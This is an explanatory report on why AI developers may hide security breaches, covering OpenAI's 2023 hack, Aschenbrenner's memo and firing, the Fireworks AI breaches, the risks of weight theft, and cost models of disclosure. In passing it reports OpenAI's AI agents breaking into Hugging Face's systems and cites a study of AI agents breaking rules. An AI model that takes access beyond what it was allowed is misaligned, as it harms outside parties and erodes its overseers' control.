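# Why AI developers may conceal security breaches, and what could make them report

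## What does it mean to conceal a breach at an AI developer?

An AI developer conceals a security breach when it knows of the breach and chooses not to tell someone who has a claim to know. Companies that build advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, hold things that competitors, criminals and foreign intelligence services want. The company is usually the first to know of a breach and often the only one, so it has to decide whom to tell. This question arose for AI developers after a 2023 break-in at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The company told its staff and board but not law enforcement, and the public learned of the break-in from the press in July 2024.

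An intrusion is unauthorized access to a developer's systems, accounts or premises, including by an employee who exceeds the access their job allows. "Security breach" also covers cases in which a developer's own AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) break into someone else's systems. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026 to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Disclosure means telling a particular audience about a breach.

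### What an intruder can take

Security researchers worry most about a model's weights, the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that hold what the model has learned. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, singles them out because they contain the product of everything that goes into training, including data, computing power and research. Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. According to RAND, the thief then needs only computing power and the model's architecture (its structure before training) to run the model. The computing power cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) at the time, and the weights might reveal the architecture.

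The theft of a model can also harm people outside the company. A developer that runs its model on its own machines can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Anthropic did so with users whose activity could have supported biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026). These safeguards don't work once the model runs on somebody else's hardware. Justin Cappos, a security researcher at New York University, told CBS News that "those safeguards are gone" in models whose makers publish the weights. The same is true of stolen models.

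Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to design and train a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares their theft with the theft of weights. Stolen weights give the thief one working model immediately, while a thief who steals a training method must still train a model but can use the method on every later model too. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had obtained this method before publication could have improved every language model they went on to train. Using such a method requires computing power, data and capable engineers, so algorithmic secrets matter most to rival companies and to states. They are also hard to protect, because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and some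 fit into a few sentences. An intruder who gets no further than the staff chat may still obtain something valuable.

Source code contains some of these secrets. A custom training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines, and the code may be the most complete description of the pipeline that exists. It can also show an attacker how the company's systems fit together and where to attack next.

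Customer data matters to a different set of people. In October 2026 intruders broke into Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, and the damage spread to its customers. ua.news' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* reports that the attackers obtained transcripts of chats with the AI feature in Notion, a workspace program, along with any passwords users had typed into them. Uber is notifying almost 150,000 drivers that someone stole their personal data, according to the Russian business magazine Инк. The coding company Cursor had given Fireworks an access key. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, reports that this key opened a store of records of coding agents at work, which contained further credentials. Those credentials led to a tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace, where most of the people at risk had probably never heard of Fireworks.

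Outsiders can also copy much of what a model can do without breaking in, through distillation, which means collecting the model's answers in bulk and training another model on them. Хакер's *В OpenAI заявляют, что прервали кампанию по дистилляции, связанную с Moonshot AI* (2026) relays OpenAI's account of a campaign that OpenAI links mainly to people connected with the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Over two days in July 2026, OpenAI logged more than 16,000 requests, from over 4,000 users, that followed a pattern designed to extract the models' hidden reasoning. The participants did not break into any databases or take the weights. A developer may well call this theft, but it is not an intrusion, and counting it as one would muddle any tally of breaches.

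### Four situations that look alike from outside

Suppose a year goes by in which the public hears of no break-in at a given developer. Any of these could be true:

- Nobody got in.
- Somebody got in and the developer never noticed.
- The developer noticed, but has told only a few people or has not yet told those affected.
- The developer noticed and decided to hide it from people with a claim to know.

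A company that does not know about a breach is not concealing it, and even well-equipped companies could realistically fail to notice one. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, and SecurityWeek pointed out in 2024 that an advanced attacker could steal model weights unnoticed. Uber's part in the Fireworks affair shows how this happens with ordinary data. The intruder used valid credentials belonging to Fireworks, and David recounts Uber's statement that its alerts never fired.

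Sometimes outsiders find a breach first, and even then it may be unclear whether the company knew about it. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes attackers who took users' prompts from three companies that host AI models. The theft lasted months, which could mean that the hosts missed it or that they knew and kept quiet.

Late disclosure is harder to classify. Fireworks detected suspicious activity on its development machines on 24 October 2026. It told Notion of an incident on 2 November, when it believed that only synthetic test data was involved. Four days later, it warned that the intruders might have reached real customer data. It published a notice about the October activity on 9 November. The sixteen days between detection and public notice do not prove a cover-up, because investigators often do not know at the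 start what an intruder touched, and Fireworks' first belief turned out to be wrong. Nothing in the published accounts shows that the company set out to hide the breach.

To show that a company concealed a breach, an outsider needs internal evidence of who knew, when they knew, and what they decided. The outsider also has to show that the people who weren't told had a claim to know. That claim can rest on a reporting law, a contract, or the fact that a person could avoid harm if told. The last basis is the hardest to define, and people can disagree in good faith about whether a company's silence in a particular case counts as concealment.

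### The audiences for a disclosure

| Audience | What it can do with the news |
|---|---|
| Staff | Change passwords, watch for a second attempt, judge how seriously their employer takes security |
| Board | Question the managers and order repairs |
| Investors | Reconsider what the company is worth |
| Affected customers, partners and individuals | Replace keys, cut connections, guard against fraud |
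| Law enforcement | Look for the intruder and warn other likely targets |
| Regulators | Check whether the company met its legal duties |
| The public, including rival developers | Decide whom to trust, and look for the same weakness at home |

A company can tell one of the audiences in this table about a breach without telling the others. In 2023, OpenAI told its staff but not the police. Fireworks notified both law enforcement and the affected customers, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Investors also had a stake in the news, since the same article reports that Fireworks was discussing new funding at a valuation of $30 billion to $40 billion, up from $17.5 billion in July. The statement "the company disclosed the breach" is therefore incomplete without whom the company told and when.

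### Who bears the cost of silence

The developer decides whether to report a breach, but much of the benefit of reporting goes to other people. This is the basic reason concealing a breach can make sense for the company but be bad for everyone else.

Concealing a breach can leave rival developers exposed. They often rent from the same cloud providers and use much of the same software, so a hole in one company's defences may well exist in another's. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that Fireworks described its breaches as part of a larger string of attacks. Google's investigators call the tactic "LLMjacking", in which criminals use stolen credentials to access a victim's AI models and then resell that access. The investigators responded to several such incidents in 2026, across a range of cloud and model providers,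 and saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. An early warning from one victim gives the next a chance to revoke exposed keys. These incidents were thefts of access and are not evidence that anyone took model weights, though a stolen credential can make either theft possible.

Governments cannot respond to a theft they have not heard about. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on whether the US government could detect and respond to AI-related threats, includes a scenario in which a foreign state steals the weights of a very powerful model from an American developer. The developer in that situation may not understand what has happened. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with over 100 expert contributors, that AI developers lack the classified threat intelligence that governments hold. A company that decides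 alone whether an intruder was a petty criminal or a foreign intelligence service therefore lacks some of the best evidence.

The danger to the public is that someone will misuse a stolen model. Nobody can recall a copied file, and a thief can retrain the model to remove its safety protections. Disclosure could still give people time to prepare. If the stolen model were good at finding software flaws, for instance, the people who maintain important systems could speed up their repairs. Theft of a weak model, or of one whose weights anyone can already download, adds little danger.

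### The public record on stolen weights

As of December 2025 there were "no confirmed, publicly documented instances of model weight theft", according to Bengio and colleagues. They mention other reported breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. They also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

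RAND's 2024 report appears to contradict them, presumably because it counts leaks, in which a copy spreads further than the developer intended, rather than thefts by someone who broke in. It counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and it cites press coverage of models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Such leaks come to light easily because the copies circulate online, but an intelligence service that had copied a model would have good reason to keep it off the internet.

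The closest later case appears to be Fireworks. According to Claims Journal, the company said the early October breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. Инк lists model weights among the compromised data. Neither report identifies whose weights these were or establishes that the intruders copied them. Fireworks gives developers access to open models, which anyone can download, but a customer's adapted version would be private. No confirmed theft of a leading developer's weights seems to have become public by mid-November 2026, though news coverage is weak evidence for that.

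How much should an empty record reassure anyone? A little arithmetic helps. Let *d* be the chance that a developer detects a theft, and *r* the chance that it discloses a theft it has detected. Let *q* be the discovery probability, the chance that outsiders learn of a theft the developer has not disclosed. (For simplicity, *q* is the same whether the developer missed the theft or hid it.) The chance that any one theft becomes public is then

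*p* = *dr* + (1 − *dr*)*q*

and if *N* thefts take place independently, the chance that the public hears of none of them is (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Nobody knows the real values, so the numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose developers detect half of all thefts and disclose 40% of those, and outsiders find out about a tenth of the rest. Then *p*, the chance that a theft becomes public, is 0.28, and three thefts would all stay hidden about 37% of the time. If developers instead detect 90% of thefts and disclose 90% of those, with outsiders still finding out about a tenth of the rest, *p* rises to about 0.83, and three thefts would all stay hidden only about 0.5% of the time. An empty public record is therefore much stronger evidence against several thefts having occurred in the second case than in the first. Telling which case is closer to reality requires knowing how often developers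 detect thefts and how often they disclose the ones they detect, but the disclosure rate is itself in dispute.

Researchers who work from public incident reports can study only the incidents that were disclosed. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) examines 18 documented cases in which AI agents broke rules, many of which the developers had disclosed themselves. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe their record as "selected by disclosure" and decline to estimate from it how often such events occur.

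The public record is even less informative about stolen algorithmic secrets than about stolen weights. Weights can fill terabytes, which RAND expects to make copying them easier to monitor, whereas a person can simply remember a training technique. If a competitor later uses that technique, outsiders will struggle to tell whether it was stolen or developed independently.

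## What happened at OpenAI in 2023, and what is disputed?

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of how the company designed its AI. The public didn't learn of the breach until 4 July 2024, when The New York Times reported it in an article that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser also ran, as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024).

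Most of what outsiders know about the break-in comes from that one article. Other outlets reported the story within days, but pieces such as Reuters' *OpenAI's internal AI details stolen in 2023 breach, NYT reports* (2024) repeated the Times's findings and so add little confirmation. The Times relied on two anonymous sources familiar with the incident. It was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement at the time, as its article acknowledged. That is a reason for some caution, although OpenAI has since confirmed the core of the story.

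### What the hacker reached

According to the two people, the hacker got into an online forum where employees discussed OpenAI's latest technologies and took details from those discussions, but did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its AI. If that is right, the hacker probably did not reach the model weights. The hacker took algorithmic secrets, or at least the parts of them that employees had posted on the forum.

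How useful the stolen information was depends on what the messages contained, and OpenAI has not published them. In November 2026, Reuters added, in an article that NDTV carried, that an outsider had taken information about GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI replied that the hacker had accessed only channels on Slack, a workplace chat program, that were available to the whole company. Reuters was probably describing the break-in that the Times had reported, but the accounts disagree enough about dates to leave room for doubt.

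OpenAI's reply does limit the possible damage, because an intruder who saw only company-wide channels could not read private conversations among executives or within a small research team. But five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company had kept much of its research documentation on Slack and on GitHub, a site for storing code. Some employees worried that a motivated intruder could find crucial information there. OpenAI, like its rival Anthropic, had tried to keep an open research culture, partly to attract researchers and partly because open discussion can lead to breakthroughs. Company-wide channels in such a culture may contain much that a competitor would want. OpenAI and one of the five people say that the company has restricted access to sensitive work.

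### Staff knew and the public did not

Executives told employees about the breach at an all-hands meeting in OpenAI's San Francisco offices in April 2023, and they also informed the board. Telling the whole staff would be odd for a company trying to hide a breach, since any employee there could have called a reporter. It could also improve security, because staff who knew that someone had been reading their messages could be more careful about what they wrote.

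According to the Times, the news led some employees to fear that a foreign adversary such as China could steal technology that might one day endanger national security, and to question how seriously OpenAI was treating its own security. None of this reached the press for about fifteen months. Even when an entire workforce knows about a breach, the chance of discovery through a leak in any given month may be low. One case isn't enough to estimate that chance, though, and this case is known only because somebody eventually talked.

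OpenAI told its staff and board about the breach but chose not to tell anyone else. Whether that counts as concealment depends on whether anyone else had a right to know. The reasons executives reportedly gave were, in effect, arguments that no one else did.

### "No customer or partner data was stolen"

The two people told the Times that executives decided against going public because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. That is a sensible test for deciding whether to warn customers, who need to know if their passwords or personal details have been stolen so that they can protect themselves. If the hacker took nothing of that kind, ChatGPT's users would not have needed to do anything in response to an announcement.

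The reason depends on OpenAI having established what the hacker took. Employees talk about customers in staff chats, so OpenAI would have needed to know which messages the hacker opened or copied to rule out a loss of customer information. It may have had good logs, or it may have relied on an early impression that later proved wrong, as Fireworks AI did in 2026. OpenAI does not appear to have published evidence either way.

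Even if the claim is entirely true, it covers only people whose data OpenAI held. The hacker took OpenAI's own technical knowledge, and others had more at stake in that than customers did. Other AI developers might have wanted to know how the intruder got in, in case they had the same weakness. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI and had an obvious interest in the theft of OpenAI's technology, but it is not publicly known whether OpenAI told Microsoft. The government also had an interest if the knowledge could help a foreign state, and the other reported reason addresses that interest.

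### "The hacker was a private individual"

The Times reported that executives did not think the break-in endangered national security, because they believed that the hacker was acting privately and had "no known ties" to any foreign state. In the next sentence, it reported that the company did not inform the FBI, but it did not explicitly connect the two. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, wrote that executives stayed away from law enforcement because they did not believe the hacker had a link to a foreign government. That is a natural reading of the Times article, but a slightly stronger claim than the original.

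The phrase "no known ties" describes only what OpenAI's executives knew, and they were poorly placed to know, because intelligence services hide their involvement and some hire outsiders. Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity lawyer, told Jackson that mercenaries as well as state-backed groups were aggressively targeting AI companies. A mercenary may have no ties to a state until one hires him. Even a hacker who really was acting alone could have sold the material afterwards, so the absence of state ties on the day of the break-in would be little reassurance.

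To judge whether a state was behind the break-in, OpenAI's security staff had whatever traces the hacker left on the company's own systems. The board could question the executives but would have had to rely on evidence they supplied, and ordinary employees were no better off. The FBI could have demanded records from internet providers, compared the break-in with others, and used other government agencies' classified intelligence, which AI developers do not have. OpenAI did not ask the FBI for help. On Jackson's reading, the belief that no state was involved became a reason for not consulting the people best able to tell.

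Despite this circularity, the executives may have had solid grounds for their conclusion. For example, the hacker may have written to the company under a real name, or boasted somewhere that investigators could trace. OpenAI does not appear to have explained publicly how its executives reached their conclusion, so outsiders can't tell whether they identified the hacker carefully or made a convenient guess. It is also unclear how sure they needed to be. Someone who is 90% confident that a thief was working alone still thinks there is a 10% chance of something much worse, and a phone call to the FBI would have harmed the company far less than a public announcement.

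A better defence of OpenAI is that the technology of early 2023 was not dangerous enough for the theft to matter much to the country. The Times gave this some support by citing studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and others, which found that the AI of the time was not significantly more dangerous than a search engine. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told the paper in June 2024 that if someone else obtained her company's latest technology, it would "probably not" do great harm to society. She added that it might "accelerate something for a bad actor down the road", but called this very speculative.

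That defence works better for a stolen model, which was out of date within a couple of years, than for stolen training methods. If the forum held such methods, then the weakness of GPT-4 as a weapon is not much comfort. If it held chatter about a product launch, the executives' judgement looks fine. The case turns on the content of messages that the public hasn't seen, and OpenAI's executives were judging the seriousness of a breach that it would have embarrassed them to report. (Whether a law would now require a report is a separate matter from whether these reasons were good ones.)

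### What OpenAI has confirmed

OpenAI told Jackson by email that "we identified and fixed the underlying issue", and that it had informed its board and employees "last year" (2023). Liz Bourgeois, a spokesperson, told the Times that OpenAI had dealt with the incident and informed the board before the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of its critics, joined the company. The reply to Reuters about Slack came more than two years later.

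| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| There was an incident, and OpenAI told its board and staff in 2023 | OpenAI, to Jackson |
| OpenAI found and fixed the fault | OpenAI alone |
| OpenAI informed the board before Aschenbrenner joined | OpenAI, to the Times |
| The hacker accessed only company-wide Slack channels | OpenAI, to Reuters in 2026 |
| The hacker stole design details but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its AI | Two anonymous people |
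| The staff meeting took place in April | Two anonymous people; OpenAI gives only the year |
| OpenAI did not tell law enforcement | The Times, apparently from the same two people |
| Executives had the two reasons above for staying silent | The Times, apparently from the same two people |
| The hacker took details about GPT-4 | Reuters, apparently from anonymous sources |

The public therefore knows the two reasons for silence only second-hand. As far as the published coverage shows, OpenAI has neither publicly defended them as its own nor disowned them. The two people may have been present when executives made the decision, or they may have been repeating what executives told the staff meeting. If they were repeating what staff were told, the public knows how the company justified its silence to employees, which might differ from its actual reasons.

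A second version of the Times article, which the Malaysian newspaper The Star printed as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, mentions the staff meeting but not the notice to the board. It also omits the end of Bourgeois's statement, which says the incident happened before Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI. The Times may have added both details after OpenAI objected to an early version, or an editor may have cut them. Either way, OpenAI's email to Jackson establishes that the board was notified. Bourgeois's claim about the timing matters more, because it contradicts Aschenbrenner's own account.

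### Aschenbrenner's memo

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which looked for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. In June 2024, a month before the Times article, he told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that he had written an internal memo in 2023 calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or important algorithmic secrets. Three people familiar with the matter later told Reuters that the memo was titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab".

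He first showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of senior managers, most of whom told him it was helpful. He said that "a few weeks later, a major security incident occurred", and this prompted him to share the memo with a couple of board members. Within days he learned that the company's leaders were very unhappy with him. The board had apparently "hassled leadership about security".

He then received what he called "an official HR warning for sharing the memo with the board". He said the person from human resources told him that worrying about spying by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and that the memo was unconstructive. He conceded that he probably wasn't at his "most diplomatic". OpenAI's published replies do not address the alleged remark about racism.

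Patel put it to Aschenbrenner that he had gone outside the chain of command, which is the obvious defence of OpenAI. Companies generally prefer that employees not take complaints straight to the directors. But Patel pointed out that the board was supposed to make sure OpenAI kept to its mission, and it needed information to do that. If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, OpenAI's executives were willing to tell directors about a break-in they had already dealt with, but disciplined an employee for telling directors that the company was still vulnerable to theft.

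### The dismissal

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. Woo and Palazzolo of the technology news site The Information first reported the firing. Citing one person with knowledge of the situation, they wrote that the company had dismissed him and another researcher for allegedly leaking information, and that it was unclear what information.

Aschenbrenner told Patel that, as he understood it, the leak was his sharing of a brainstorming document with three outside researchers for comments. The document covered the preparedness, safety and security measures that OpenAI would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across the board. He said he had removed a reference to a future computing cluster before sending it, and that sharing documents this way was "totally normal" at OpenAI. When he pressed the company to identify the confidential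 part, he said, it pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028 and not setting timelines for preparedness.

He answered that OpenAI had already published a four-year planning horizon. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) did announce a plan to solve the problem of controlling superhuman AI within four years, which points to 2027. But a deadline for a research project is not quite the same as an internal plan for when AGI might arrive, so OpenAI could argue that the document he described revealed something new, though not much if his description is accurate.

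OpenAI also said that he had been unforthcoming during its investigation, because he did not at first remember whom he had sent the document to, and that he had discussed policy with outsiders in a way it did not like. He recalled a lawyer asking him about his views on security and on government involvement in AGI, and about whether his team was loyal to the company. He said that when OpenAI fired him, it told him explicitly that the security memo was the reason this was "a firing and not a warning".

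OpenAI denies the connection. Bourgeois told the Times that the company appreciated "the concerns Leopold raised while at OpenAI" and that "this did not lead to his separation". She added that the company disagreed with many of his later claims, including his descriptions of its security.

Both sides' accounts could be close to the truth. Later in the interview, Aschenbrenner said more precisely that the deciding factor was the warning he had already received over the memo. Many employers forgive a first offence and fire someone for a second. If OpenAI did the same, its managers could sincerely say that the leak led to his dismissal, and he could sincerely say that he would have kept his job if he had never gone to the board. The denial would still be misleading, because the first "offence" would have been raising a security concern with directors. But if nobody at OpenAI said the words he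 attributes to them, one side's account is false.

Neither side appears to have published the HR warning or a dismissal letter, so the public has to weigh Aschenbrenner's account against OpenAI's denial. OpenAI did not reply when Transformer asked for comment in June 2024 for *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. In *OpenAI #8*, the newsletter writer thezvi noted that more than a week had passed without a denial. He judged that, if the account was true and complete, the leak was at best a pretext for the firing, but added that this was only Aschenbrenner's side. The silence is weak evidence, because companies often refuse to discuss why they fired someone, and OpenAI did deny the account a few weeks later.

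Both parties had something to gain from their version. Aschenbrenner gave the interview as he was launching an investment fund built on his predictions about AGI (Goldman, 2025, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*), and a story about being punished for his foresight could help promote the fund. But he also says he gave up close to a million dollars in OpenAI shares because he would not sign an agreement restricting what he could say. This is decent evidence that he believed his account, but weaker evidence that he understood OpenAI's motives, which an employee usually has to infer.

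### One incident or two?

The accounts also conflict over when things happened:

- The Times reported that Aschenbrenner sent his memo to the board after the early-2023 breach.
- Aschenbrenner says that he wrote the memo first, that an incident followed a few weeks later, and that he then took the memo to board members.
- OpenAI says that it had dealt with the incident and told the board before he joined.
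- Reuters reported in 2026 that he shared the memo with some board members later in 2023, after an outsider had hacked into OpenAI and taken details about GPT-4.

Part of the conflict disappears if we distinguish when Aschenbrenner wrote the memo from when he sent it to the board. The Times and Reuters both describe him sending it, and he agrees that he did so after an incident. Retellings have made the order less clear. Morris (2024) wrote in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* that the breach "led" Aschenbrenner to send the memo, but the Times had said only that he sent it afterwards.

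Aschenbrenner's and OpenAI's accounts still contradict each other, but on the narrow question of when he started, the evidence supports OpenAI. Patel described him as having spent less than a year at the company, and OpenAI fired him in April 2024, so he can't have started before April 2023, when executives told staff about the break-in. He was also part of the initial superalignment team, which OpenAI announced that July. The break-in happened early in the year, before he worked there, so he could not have written an internal memo a few weeks before it.

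There may have been only one incident, whose timing Aschenbrenner described loosely. As a new arrival, he probably missed the April meeting. He might have written the memo, then heard about the earlier break-in, and in the interview confused the date it happened with the date he found out. The Times assumed he meant the early-2023 break-in, writing that he had "alluded to the breach" on the podcast, and Bourgeois answered on the same assumption. The hack Reuters describes also looks much like the one in the Times, since in both an outsider got into staff chat and took technical details.

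The other possibility is that there was a second incident later in 2023. This fits Aschenbrenner's account, which he gave within about a year of the events. It is also compatible with the Reuters article, where "later that year" refers to when the memo was shared and the hack is undated. OpenAI's statement that it had handled "this incident" before he arrived would then be accurate, but about a different incident from the one that led him to go to the board.

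The transcript on Patel's website contains another clue. A footnote at the words "major security incident" explains that an item previously linked there "was not the major security incident Leopold was referring to". The footnote does not identify the item. The correction would be strong evidence for a second incident if the link went to coverage of the early-2023 break-in, but would have no bearing if it went to an unrelated episode. An archived copy of the page might show where the link went.

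The sources don't establish whether there were one or two incidents. The dates suggest two, but the descriptions suggest one. If there were two, the reasons that executives reportedly gave for their silence apply only to the earlier break-in. There would be no public account of what the intruder took in the later one, whom OpenAI told, or why it kept quiet.

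## What does a developer gain and risk by keeping a breach quiet?

A developer that admits to a breach may lose recruits, customers and investors, and may face lawsuits and official inquiries. Fear of these consequences would tempt any developer to keep quiet, and by November 2026 the sums at stake were very large. No public evidence shows that such fears led OpenAI to stay silent about a breach in 2023, and neither of the reasons its executives reportedly gave had to do with money.

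### Reputation

Anthropic has built its reputation on caution. The commentary site The State of AI describes the company's warnings about existential risk as "product differentiation" that sets it apart from OpenAI, where its founders used to work. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "double- and triple-checking that those AI systems are safe and secure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

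A company that makes such promises has more to lose from a breach than one that never claimed to be careful. People who learn that it could not protect its own files, including customers, may also doubt its judgement about which models are safe to release, even though guarding files and testing models are separate jobs. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the general risk in its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic warned there that failing to manage AI safety risks could hurt its brand and its results.

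A good reputation also attracts staff. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who joined Anthropic in 2026 and resigned the same year, came because of its reputation for safety, according to The State of AI. News of a breach could deter people who choose an employer for its principles. But they are probably also the most likely to object if managers hide a breach, so a developer that conceals one to stay attractive to them is relying on them not to talk.

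### Customers and governments

A customer that hears of a breach can hold back its next order until it gets answers, and many of Anthropic's large customers feed confidential code and documents into its models. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to 30 September 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic's landmark IPO* (2026). AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026) reports that more than 1,900 customers spend over $1 million a year. At its October pace, Anthropic would take in about $81 billion a year, a company figure cited in Goel's *Inside Anthropic's mega $64 billion IPO*.

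Anthropic is in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. The company told investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay or forgo purchases or to demand extra contractual protections, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Customers could respond to a breach in the same ways.

Rivals would be glad to help them leave. Semafor's *OpenAI files to go public in major test of AI investment boom* reported in June 2026 that OpenAI had announced new tools for corporate customers, which many people took as a sign that Anthropic was winning that market. When two companies court the same buyers, a breach at one gives the other's sales staff something to bring up. (That is a guess about how sales staff behave, not a documented case.)

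However, customers can't leave quickly. Many have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into the systems they use to test and release software. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimates that a lead on benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) has a half-life of six to twelve months, whereas the cost of switching suppliers does not decline that way. A disclosed breach would therefore probably cost a developer more in delayed new contracts than in departing customers.

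A government customer can leave much faster. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", and a divided appeals court panel upheld that label in September, as Nolan recounts. The dispute did not involve a breach, but a developer in such a dispute has an extra reason not to give officials evidence that its security is poor.

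### Investors

AI developers need a lot of outside money because their revenue, though huge, isn't keeping up with their spending (Primack, 2026, *Anthropic files for its IPO*). Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months (The Tech Portal, 2026, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*). On 18 November, Anthropic priced its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, at $83 a share, which raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting staff share options and similar claims. The shares closed their first day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

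OpenAI has not yet held its planned share sales. *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) reports that the company filed confidentially for an IPO on 8 June 2026 and last raised money in March, at a valuation of $852 billion. AI Central relays a Financial Times report from 31 October that OpenAI had cut the target for its next private round from $30 billion to about $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. *Anthropic eyes $1.4 trillion IPO valuation* (2026), published on 11 November, still gives the target as $30 billion and mentions a possible listing early in 2027.

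A breach announcement costs a developer most just before it sells shares. Anthropic expected to raise about $79.4 billion from its offering, so a 1% lower price would have cost the company roughly $800 million in cash and its shareholders as a whole about $15 billion on paper. Staff had money at stake too, because the terms let employees other than the founders sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day. Telling investors about a breach may also inform competitors, because Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic and sell their own AI models.

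Investors can quickly change their estimate of a developer's worth. Cyprus Mail reported that in late October, some cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed some of its finances. Technology shares were falling at the time, so the disclosure was not the only cause.

Anthropic's share sale also offers a rough test of how investors respond to a break-in. In early October, the security start-up Cathedral told Anthropic that its researchers had got into Anthropic's internal systems, as Инк recounts. The public found out hours after Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October, according to Independent en Español's *Startup de inteligencia artificial logra hackear a Anthropic*. Three weeks later, investors paid more than the $70 to $78 a share that Anthropic had proposed on 10 November. The news evidently didn't ruin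 the sale, but nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without it. Anthropic also said that Cathedral had not reached its model weights, its code or its customers' conversations with Claude, and investors might respond very differently to a theft of weights.

### Legal and political attention

Disclosing a breach gives a starting point to anyone who wants to sue or investigate the developer. OpenAI faced scrutiny from local, state and federal officials, including the White House, after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, NDTV reports. Cathedral's report on Anthropic circulated among federal agencies, according to Инк, and an unnamed senior official said that if a company only months old could get in, China would have little trouble.

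Officials may also consider a problem more serious than the developer does. In June 2026, the government treated some of Anthropic's models as dangerous because of a flaw that the company called minor. Fortune (2026) reports that dozens of security executives signed a letter describing the capability as normal for any model that writes secure code. After such a dispute, a developer's executives may hesitate to report a small intrusion.

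Attention can also force a company to slow down. According to one of NDTV's sources, the OpenAI executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security work in August 2026. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security". If he is right, executives may fear the delay caused by repairs after a disclosure as much as the embarrassment.

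### When silence is cheaper

Suppose a company looks only at its own costs. Public disclosure now would cost it *D*. If it keeps quiet and outsiders find out later, it loses *L*, plus a penalty *F* for having hidden the breach. Let *p* be the discovery probability, which the earlier formula for stolen weights called *q*. Silence then costs *p*(*L* + *F*) on average, and it is the cheaper choice as long as

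*p*(*L* + *F*) < *D*

In an example with invented numbers, disclosing a breach costs a developer $100 million (*D*). If the developer stays quiet, it has a 30% chance of being exposed (*p*), which would cost it $150 million (*L*) plus a $1 million penalty (*F*). *L* is larger than *D* because an exposed company has to answer for its silence as well as for the breach. The expected cost of silence is 0.3 × $151 million = $45.3 million, less than half the cost of disclosure. With the other numbers unchanged, disclosure would become cheaper only if the chance of exposure rose above about 66% or the penalty rose above about $183 million.

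| Penalty *F* ($ million) | Disclosure is cheaper if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 0.50 |
| 183 | 0.30 |
| 850 | 0.10 |

The penalty needed to make disclosure cheaper than concealment grows with the company's value. Suppose news of a serious theft would take 1% off a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which makes *D* $15 billion. The 1% is invented, not estimated from share prices after real breaches. If, as before, *L* is one and a half times *D* and *p* is 0.3, *F* would have to exceed $27.5 billion.

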